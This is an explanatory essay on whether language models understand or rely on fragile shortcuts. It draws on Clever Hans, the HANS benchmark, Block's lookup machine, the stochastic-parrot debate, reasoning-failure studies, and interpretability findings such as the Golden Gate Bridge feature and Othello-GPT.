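# Do language models understand, or do they rely on fragile tricks?

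## What counts as understanding and what counts as a trick

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their answers often read as if the model had understood the question. But the same model may fail when someone changes a name, adds an irrelevant detail, or asks something easy but slightly odd, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash down the street. Some researchers conclude that the models rely on fragile tricks. Others think the models understand and fail for other reasons, and a third group thinks this is a false choice. People had trouble telling tricks from understanding before computers existed, most famously with a horse called Clever Hans.

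### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, name musical notes and work out dates. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, found no trickery. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, described the controlled tests that explained the performance.

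Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. When Hans was shown a number on a card, he tapped the right number in 98 percent of 42 trials if the questioner knew it, and in 8 percent of 49 trials if no one did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters repeated the sums knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31 right. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89 percent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 percent of the time when he could not.

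The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the cue on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times. The same cues explained behavior that spectators took for thought. Hans tapped faster for large numbers because von Osten bent further forward when asking for them, and Hans sometimes seemed to catch himself just before making a mistake because the jerk had come a little late.

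A right answer does not show how the horse, or anything else, reached it. Hans's record under the usual conditions was excellent, and more testing under those conditions would only have made it look better. Pfungst found Hans's method by changing something that should have made no difference to a horse that could add. Hans's real skill was not arithmetic but detecting movements so small that most onlookers never noticed them.

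### How a language model is trained

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The best pet is a", it might give "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. Training computes a penalty, normally −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 3 if *p* was 0.05. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over an enormous collection of text. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

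This procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities. One crude way is to count how often each word has followed the previous few. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe the sceptical view as holding that language models do much the same on a vast scale, perhaps with some cleverer rules of thumb. They reply that we can infer little about the method from the training goal. A model could complete "47 + 38 =" by recalling the sum from its training text, by combining a guess at the rough size with a rule about last digits, or by carrying out the addition, and all three methods would result in the same low penalty.

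### Shortcuts

The technical word for this kind of trick is "shortcut". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Such a rule works on familiar inputs by using a cue that merely tends to accompany the right answer. If cows stand on grass in most of the training photographs, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach.

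In a toy experiment from the same work, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with that layout but dropped to chance when the positions changed, so it had learned location and ignored shape. People expect the rule to be about shape, but rules about location or the number of white pixels fitted the training pictures equally well.

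An early case from language became the standard reference. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies the truth of another, the hypothesis; when it does, the right label is "entailment". By 2019 several systems scored well on MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that the systems were using a simple rule: answer "entailment" if all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The rule gets this pair right:

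- Premise: The judge was paid by the actor. Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

It gets the next one wrong, because the words are the same and the roles are reversed:

- Premise: The actor was paid by the judge. Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

McCoy and colleagues found that the MNLI training data favored the rule, with 2,158 examples supporting it and 261 contradicting it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise, which a model could learn to treat as a separate exception. They therefore built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The overlap rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

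All four systems tested behaved as the overlap rule predicts. They were nearly always right when the answer was "entailment", but when it wasn't, most scores were below 10 percent, where guessing would have given 50. The best of the four was BERT, a forerunner of today's language models that Google trained to fill in missing words. It had scored 84 percent on MNLI. People found the new sentences hard too. Crowd workers averaged 76 percent, but they were almost equally accurate whether or not the answer was "entailment", a pattern the overlap rule would not produce. Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

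McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 sentence pairs of the HANS type to the training data, none of them from the test itself, and most of the failures went away. The improvement extended to some, but not all, of the sentence types they had held out of training. Much of the problem therefore came from training data that had never penalised the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT trained in the ordinary way still reaches only 9.5 percent accuracy on the pairs where word overlap misleads. Accuracy rises to 54 percent after a procedure that searches for shortcuts and trains against them, though results vary widely between runs. Word overlap still seems to influence larger models too. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that they mostly drew inferences from metaphors better when the two sentences shared more words, though sentence length varied along with overlap and may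 account for part of the difference.

### Understanding

Philosophers disagree about the details, but many hold that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and that this grasp lets a person answer correctly when the facts change in new ways. The first idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections", and Jonathan Kvanvig, Stephen Grimm and Wayne Riggs have each developed a version of it. For the second, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and others, who argue that grasping connections gives people abilities that merely accepting the facts does not. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others.

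The changed cases include ones that never happen. Robert Nozick wrote that explanation places a thing among its actual connections, while understanding places it in "a network of possibility". Suppose a thermostat controls a boiler and the boiler heats two radiators. Someone who understands the system can say that turning down the thermostat will cool both radiators, and that closing the valve on one radiator will not turn down the thermostat. Memorising last winter's temperature readings would not enable someone to say this. Alison Hills makes a similar point about reasons. A person may accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the needy, but have little idea how the second claim supports the first, and so be unable to draw further inferences from the connection.

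This definition does not mention any feeling of insight, so it leaves open whether a thing that understands must be conscious. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often wrongly believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle. Beckmann and Queloz start from a similar definition and divide understanding in language models into three tiers.

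Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa doubt that understanding involves any special ability. Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge already requires a person to keep track of changes. For example, someone knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green. If Sullivan and Khalifa are right, correct answers to changed cases may be evidence of something closer to knowledge than to understanding, though that would still be much more than a shortcut.

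### Block's machine

If understanding shows itself in new cases, an obvious test is to ask many new questions. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no such test could be conclusive, however good the answers. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view was inspired by Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

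Block notes that people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. He imagines a very large team writing out every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point. A machine stores the whole list. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in the replies belongs to the people who wrote them. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

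The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. On Block's own rough figures, with 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from and a hundred sentences in an hour-long conversation, the list would hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But size does limit the machines people can build. No language model could store a reply to every prompt, so one that handles prompts nobody has written before must use a method that needs less storage.

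That method need not be understanding. Block also describes a machine that combines a much smaller store of conversations with "a bag of tricks" borrowed from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist. Weizenbaum's program looked for key words, so any sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It had about two hundred lines of code and fooled people in short conversations. People who think language models run on tricks have in mind something like Block's hybrid, but with far more and far better tricks.

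Block held that Martians with quite different inner workings from ours could be fully intelligent. His argument rules out only certain ways of producing the behaviour, such as looking up the reply. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, agrees that the lookup machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal process.

### Competence and performance

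Linguists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Block discusses an example from Noam Chomsky, in which people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length but fail on very long ones because they run out of memory or their attention wanders. Failure alone therefore does not prove that an ability is missing. Hans is the opposite case, because he performed well without the competence that his performance suggested.

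BERT shows how hard the distinction can be to apply. On questions such as whether "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT was wrong every time. Yet other research had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which takes at least some ability to tell subject from object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the information, but that its training on MNLI had not made clear how the information bears on inference. One can describe this as competence that did not reach performance, or say that a system that has the information about who saw whom but doesn't use it when asked does not yet understand the question. An appeal to hidden competence could excuse any failure, so it carries weight only when someone identifies what interfered and shows that the right answer appears once the interference is gone.

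### Two kinds of edit

Researchers mostly look for shortcuts by editing prompts, the texts a model responds to. If an edit preserves the meaning, the answer should stay the same. In one early example, researchers added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the share of words it has in common with the premise without changing whether the premise implies it. The answer should change when an edit changes the meaning, as swapping the judge and the actor does. Two prompts form a minimal pair if they differ in a single fact that reverses the right answer.

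Edits that preserve meaning and edits that change it catch different faults, so passing one test is little evidence of passing the other. A model that answers "entailment" to everything would never change its answer after a meaning-preserving edit, but it would fail one half of every minimal pair. Real systems have come close to this. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) tested models trained on MNLI that answered "entailment" for 94.7 percent of the HANS examples, when the correct share is half. A model that changed its answer at every edit would have the opposite fault. To show understanding, a model must keep its answer when the meaning stays the same and switch to the right one when the meaning changes.

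Researchers can also delete information a reader would need. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from inference questions and found that models answering directly kept between 36 and 72 percent of their performance on MNLI, much more than on ANLI, a harder collection. The models did not have the full sentences to read, so the remaining performance might come from cues in the other words or from memory of test questions in the training text. All eight large language models in the study showed the same shortcut pattern on items they had not seen, which memory of those items cannot explain. The study concludes that holding up under such changes proves neither understanding nor memorisation.

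### Reliability, mechanism and the word "understanding"

Arguments about language models often mix three questions: how reliable the behaviour is, what mechanism produces it, and whether that mechanism deserves to be called understanding. Reliability can be measured, but the result means little without the test conditions. For example, the horse Clever Hans read numbers with 98 percent accuracy when his questioner could see the card, and 8 percent when the questioner could not.

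To find the mechanism, researchers have to rule out rival explanations and, if possible, intervene, as Pfungst did by staying bent over after the seventh tap. Editing prompts can rule out some of them, but two different mechanisms may give the same answers on every prompt anyone has tried.

Whether the mechanism counts as understanding depends partly on what we mean by the word. Few people would say that a pocket calculator understands numbers, even though it adds reliably and engineers know exactly how it works. A tired accountant understands numbers but still makes mistakes. Block and the critic who replied to him agree on how the table machine works and that it is not intelligent, but they disagree about why it is not.

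Even someone who cares only about whether a model is reliable at a task has reason to ask how it does the task. Tests cover only the conditions that testers think of, and knowing the mechanism helps to predict where the model will stop being reliable. The horse Hans answered well when the questioner was up to three and a half metres away, but got nothing right beyond four and a half metres. We would expect that limit if he was watching for a nod, but not if he was doing sums.

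## The case that language models run on fragile tricks

Sceptics argue that text alone, however much of it there is, cannot teach a system what the text means. They also point to experiments in which language models that do well on ordinary questions go wrong when researchers change something that should make no difference.

### The octopus

By 2020, researchers were writing that BERT and similar models "understood" language. The computational linguists Bender and Koller objected in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU means natural language understanding. They distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a text file. Meaning links a form to something outside language, above all the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker is trying to get across. They write meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where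 *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can convey. For "Open the window!", *i* is the speaker's wish to have a certain window open. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. They define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Because its training data contains expressions but not intents, they conclude that it cannot learn how the two go together.

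They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a very intelligent octopus that knows no English and cannot see the islands, taps the cable. After listening for a long time, O can accurately predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

O manages the small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O says that and A is satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and O has nothing useful to offer. In Bender and Koller's view, O's earlier messages made sense only because A made sense of them. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to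 get away with this!" when they typed in a similar plea.

Their second example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown what any program does when it runs. The model is then asked to run one. Bender and Koller agree that this is unfair and say that is their point, because the training data left out what the model needed. Colleagues told them that real code collections include unit tests, which state the right output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some of Java's meaning from these tests, if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They count this as partial "grounding", meaning contact with what the symbols are about.

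They add that children do not learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learn words best when a caregiver names something they are already looking at. But no child has read as much text as a language model, so this evidence may not apply to models.

Bender and Koller argue that more text would not make up for the missing meanings, because people always have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. This holds only if O must store every reply, as Block's machine does. Their story does not rule out a more compact method of capturing how ropes and sticks behave. O might work out from the messages that a longer catapult arm throws a coconut further, and answer correctly when A changes the design, yet still be unable to pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit.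 It would then fail Bender and Koller's definition of understanding but partly meet the one based on grasping connections. Their expectations have also dated. A comment on the online essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that they thought no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals".

### Stochastic parrots

The argument became famous under the name "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). The paper is mainly about the harms of large language models, such as biased text and misdirected research effort. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that the text seems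 coherent because readers automatically imagine a speaker with beliefs and aims behind it.

The literary historian Ted Underwood replies in *Mapping Latent Spaces* that historians often find meaning in things no single author intended, such as nursery rhymes and ruins. This is a good defence of studying the text that models produce, but it does not imply that the models understand anything.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues also argue from experiments that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models do well on language tests. They write that researchers can show this by removing accidental cues from the tests. Bender and Koller describe an example from 2019. BERT had done surprisingly well at judging arguments, but its score fell to chance when Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao added negated copies of the questions, so that words like "not" no longer hinted at the right answer.

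Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, explained in a 2026 essay, *No, AI is not a Stochastic Parrot*, that the phrase applies to language models and not to AI systems more broadly. "Parroting" means learning by predicting the next piece of text, not playing back whole texts word for word. Mitchell says the phrase was also meant to name the mistake people make when they associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the vocabulary more generally, arguing that "artificial intelligence" does not name a coherent set of technologies.

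Mitchell is right that fluency is poor evidence of intelligence, but a fluent model could still be intelligent, so the question of what the models are doing remains. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* criticizes people for using "stochastic parrot" to make at least seven different claims and switching between them when challenged. One is that models only track which words tend to follow others, which the essay says was already untrue of GPT-2. Another is that a model cannot take responsibility for what it says, which could be true even if it reasoned well. A third is that apparent reasoning is a surface pattern left by training and will collapse on unfamiliar inputs. According to the essay, this third claim is the easiest of the seven to test.

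The argument about learning is also hard to apply to today's models, which developers train further on people's ratings, on images and on whether the code they write works. Bender and Koller said that their argument does not cover systems whose training supplies more than form. *Polly Wants a Better Argument* says that if the argument concerns only systems that learn to predict text, it concerns a type no longer at the frontier, and that applying it to newer models goes beyond its premises. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) likewise says that the phrase described a single stage of training. A sceptic can reply that training a model on whether its code works does little to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. Still, describing how today's models learned to predict text cannot settle what they understand, so the sceptical case now depends mostly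 on experiments.

### A "brittle mirage"

Many models use chain-of-thought reasoning, which means they write out intermediate steps before they answer. This often improves their answers. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) asked whether models work through these steps or reproduce patterns from their training. Outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on, so the group trained its own models from scratch on an artificial task.

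The task applies two operations to strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the string after each. The researchers chose every training example, so they knew which combinations each model had been trained on.

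The models got the whole solution right 100 percent of the time on those combinations. Accuracy fell to 0.01 percent when a model was trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, and to zero when the test included an operation missing from training.

One model had practised every pair except shift-then-shift. When tested on that pair, it did the first shift correctly every time but almost always gave the wrong final string. In its training, a rotation had always followed a first shift, so it could have learned what to do second without using the instruction. The researchers trained another model only on rotate-then-shift, then asked it for shift-then-rotate. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, but they give different strings halfway. The model kept to the order it knew, so its intermediate steps were all wrong, but checking only its final answers, which were all correct,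 would have missed this.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with one number of steps could not solve problems with a different number. The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced tokens in the prompts, and accuracy fell most when they damaged the letters or the operations. This result is weaker evidence, because damaging the string also changes the problem.

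Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. They measure the gap between training and test problems by the total variation distance, Δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of problems. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*)

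where *B* is the largest possible error on one problem and *n* is the number of training examples. A wider gap therefore allows a larger error, but does not require one. A system that had really learned the two operations would make no errors at any value of Δ. And when training and test do not overlap at all, as with the missing pair, the right-hand side is at least 2*B*, which is twice the largest error possible, so the theorem rules nothing out. It is the experiments that have to carry the claim.

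Zhao and colleagues partly answer the usual objection that results from small models may not hold for large ones. They trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and size made little difference to the pattern. They also trained two existing models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same task and saw similar trends.

A better objection is that the training was narrow. Training on two operations and three practised pairs does little to teach a model that it can follow each instruction separately. Commercial models learn from text in which people combine millions of words and procedures in different ways, and that variety might teach them what the artificial task did not. The failures were also easy to repair. Models quickly learned to handle a missing combination once such examples made up about 0.015 percent of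 the extra training data. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that models need to have met a similar pattern, but it could equally mean that the models lacked very little. A good test would be whether practice on one missing combination also improves performance on others.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

Commercial models can also fail on problems in plain English. For example, if Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does each brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave models four versions of this problem that differed only in the numbers, none above seven. They tested each model on each version at least 30 times, with several styles of instruction.

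Most of the ordinary language models were right less than 40 percent of the time, and some were never right. The best were GPT-4o at 59 percent, Claude 3 Opus at 51 percent and GPT-4 at 48 percent, but accuracy varied widely between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another, and asking it to think carefully did not remove this variation. Wrong answers often came with confident, plausible explanations. On the versions that were hard for the models, the most common answer was a wrong number, so taking a majority vote over many attempts would not have helped.

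The researchers then checked whether the models lacked some basic skill. They kept the first sentence of the problem but asked instead how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition. Models that had failed the original did well on all three, and the swings mostly disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably combine these skills to work out that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

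A model may do well on a published problem because the problem was in its training data. The team released the problem in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that June, solved nearly all of it. But its accuracy dropped sharply on a similar, unreleased version that mentioned both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspected that the published problem was in Claude's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. Llama went from almost no right answers to nearly all right on most versions, but still did badly on the one with Alice and Bob. This result makes their explanation plausible but doesn't prove that the same thing happened to Claude.

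Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, did better but still had large swings. For these the researchers used newer problems, including one about male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters. Some models that did very well on competition mathematics did badly on it:

| Model | MATH-500 (competition problems) | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
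| s1.1-32B | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 90% | 53% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 90% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94% | 0.3% |

The best reply comes from the same study, in which two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70 percent on the newer problems and varied only slightly when the numbers changed. Nezhurina and colleagues caution that these models may have seen similar problems in training, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. Still, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), the first version of the paper, reported a "dramatic breakdown" in all leading models, and the 2026 version narrows this to "most". Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their problems are not varied enough. The results are good evidence that many models of 2024 and 2025 lacked a dependable grasp of a simple structure, but they do not show that language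 models in general cannot have one.

### Potemkin understanding

We usually accept a good definition as a sign that a person understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. If language models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they may pass the keystone without understanding. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

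In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, correctly answered that it did not. A person who could explain the scheme and tell that the word did not rhyme would be unlikely to choose it.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40 percent of the time at producing an example and 40 percent of the time at editing one. For recognising examples, the study reports a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the models were wrong in about 27 percent of cases, which is high for concepts they had just defined but well short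 of a complete failure.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example of a concept and later to judge whether it was one. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its example in about 32 percent of cases, and o3-mini's in less than 2 percent. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, then graded their answers. The grades were wrong about 31 percent of the time on average, and o3-mini did no better than the others. Claude, for instance, correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked its answer wrong. The researchers argue that every such disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grading. But some disagreements might instead be slips by a model that does understand the concept.

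The argument works only if people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors, but did not report people's scores on the same tasks. Some students can recite a definition and still misapply it, and the researchers say that we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before trusting the definition. To allow for this, they looked at cases in which a model had both defined a concept and classified several examples correctly, and found that it was only modestly more likely to get the next ten right.

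The study's strongest conclusion is its narrower one, that an exam that shows whether a person understands may not show whether a model does, because its designers wrote it to catch human mistakes. This would be true even if the models understood most of these concepts fairly well.

### From failure to "never understood"

In each study, the researchers use a model's failures to reinterpret its successes. Pfungst could do this with Clever Hans because the questioner's head movements explained both the horse's successes and its failures. Without such an explanation, we need to ask what else could produce the same mixture of right and wrong answers.

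GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus probably solved the Alice problem properly on some attempts and used a cruder method on others, depending on details that should not have mattered. GPT-4's errors were spread too unevenly over the four versions to be occasional slips in a sound method. A single crude shortcut does not fit well either. Nezhurina and colleagues found that weak models sometimes reached the right number through mistakes that cancelled out, but when GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were right, their written reasoning was right too. They conclude that the ability was present but fragile, and that the models could not use it reliably. Written steps are imperfect evidence of how a model got its answer, as the letter task showed.

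A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the models understood. On the account of understanding given earlier, a person who grasps how a family fits together can still answer when the facts change. Someone who answers correctly when Alice has six sisters but not when she has four has not grasped it. Researchers have found neurons that each handle a narrow range of sums, which makes it easier to believe that a model's skill might consist of many such partial methods. The sceptic can also accept that these methods are powerful. The mathematician Terence Tao has suggested "general cleverness" as a name for the ability to solve many hard problems by somewhat ad hoc means.

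But if enough tricks can produce any result, no result could count against the view, so sceptics have to say in advance where the tricks will fail. The studies described here make such predictions, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the charge of brittleness is getting weaker as models reach expert level in mathematics. An easy way to check would be to give current models new family problems, with unpublished wording and several sets of numbers. If the models solved them with every set of numbers, memory of the old problems could not be the reason, and this part of the sceptical case would no longer apply to them.

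Such a test should include people. None of the three studies reports in its main text how a group of people scored on the same tasks, and assuming that people find them easy is risky. People also struggled with the sentence pairs that exposed BERT's weaknesses, but they made different kinds of mistakes, so the test should compare patterns of errors as well as scores.

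## The case that language models understand

While sceptics rely mainly on wrong answers, people who think that language models understand point to structures that researchers have found inside the networks, which tie many separate facts together. They also reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can only match patterns. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) say in *Understanding Large Language Models* that this argument is based on a misunderstanding of optimisation, the process that adjusts a network to reduce its errors.

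Training doesn't specify how a model should predict text, so the model keeps whatever improves its predictions. For example, Beckmann and Queloz write that a model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if this helps it predict text, but not otherwise. Most text is about something, so keeping track of what it is about may be one of the more efficient ways to predict a lot of it.

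On this view, models can understand some of what they write about without understanding all of it. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models memorise passages and often use crude cues. They claim that some answers come from something better than this, and that we have to look at the computation to find out which. We can't tell from success alone, even success in producing new mathematical results, because Block's machine would also succeed.

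Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers of understanding differ in what they connect. Conceptual understanding connects the many appearances of one thing, such as a bridge's name, description and photograph. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and can update them as the world changes. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that accounts for all of them.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

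A network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. A vector of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and one of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space, and they call these directions features. The further a token's vector extends in a feature's direction, the more strongly the model represents that feature's concept.

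A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes some interference and makes features hard to find, since each number in the vector contributes to many of them. To separate the features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's vectors from a large set of directions, using only a few for each vector.

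In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the prompt named it, described it as "the colored bridge in SF", mentioned it in another language or showed a picture of it. The feature reached its strongest values only when the prompt mentioned or showed the bridge, so it was not just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

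The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge. When someone asked about its physical form, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables, whereas before it had said that it had no physical form.

Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise the objection that a feature could rise and fall with mentions of the bridge without being about the bridge. Anything that predicts data from a complicated process well must contain variables that follow parts of that process, but a variable can do this without meaning anything, as a barometer's needle does when it follows the air pressure.

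They reply that a representation must help cause the model's behaviour towards the thing it represents, and that the model must use it in a way that explains the model's success. Some philosophers add that it must be possible to apply a concept wrongly. Claude seems to do this when it calls itself a bridge, but this is a mistake only if the feature's function is to represent the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that training gives the feature this function, because training selects internal states for what they do, much as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood.

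This is stronger evidence against the objection about mere correlation than against the one about meaning. However, setting a feature to ten times its maximum puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can control the output, but not how much it normally contributes.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. Llama-3.1 70B got 75 percent right after one worked example and 88 percent after 24. In the middle and later layers, the researchers found a set of directions in the model's internal vectors along which the relations between concepts stayed much the same when they changed the worked examples. They then damaged the prompt and restored only this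 part of the vectors, using values from a run with the prompt intact. They conclude from this and related tests that the model relies on these directions to choose its answer.

Bender and Koller would still ask what connects any of this to the world outside the text. The bridge feature is a partial answer, because it also responds to pictures, which the octopus in their thought experiment never saw.

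### A record of a changing board

A network could store a fixed fact, such as the bridge's location, as a strong connection from the bridge feature to a feature for being in San Francisco. The best-known evidence that a network can also track facts that change from one sentence to the next comes from the board game Othello.

In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show what colour each disc is now. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on such lists without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves reliably, even in games with an opening that the researchers had left out of training. Games with that opening make up a quarter of all possible games.

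The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by training probes, which are small separate models that predict a given fact from a network's vectors. Simple probes failed to identify which squares held black or white discs, but more complex ones succeeded, with error rates as low as 1.7 percent. A sceptic could answer that a climate model contains jet streams in much the same sense. An expert could find them in its numbers, but no part of the model stands for a jet stream, and nobody thinks the model understands jet streams.

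A second team looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and simple probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly. Both teams also altered the record inside the network, for example by changing the colour of a disc, and the network then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. So the network stores the record in a simple form and uses it to choose its moves.

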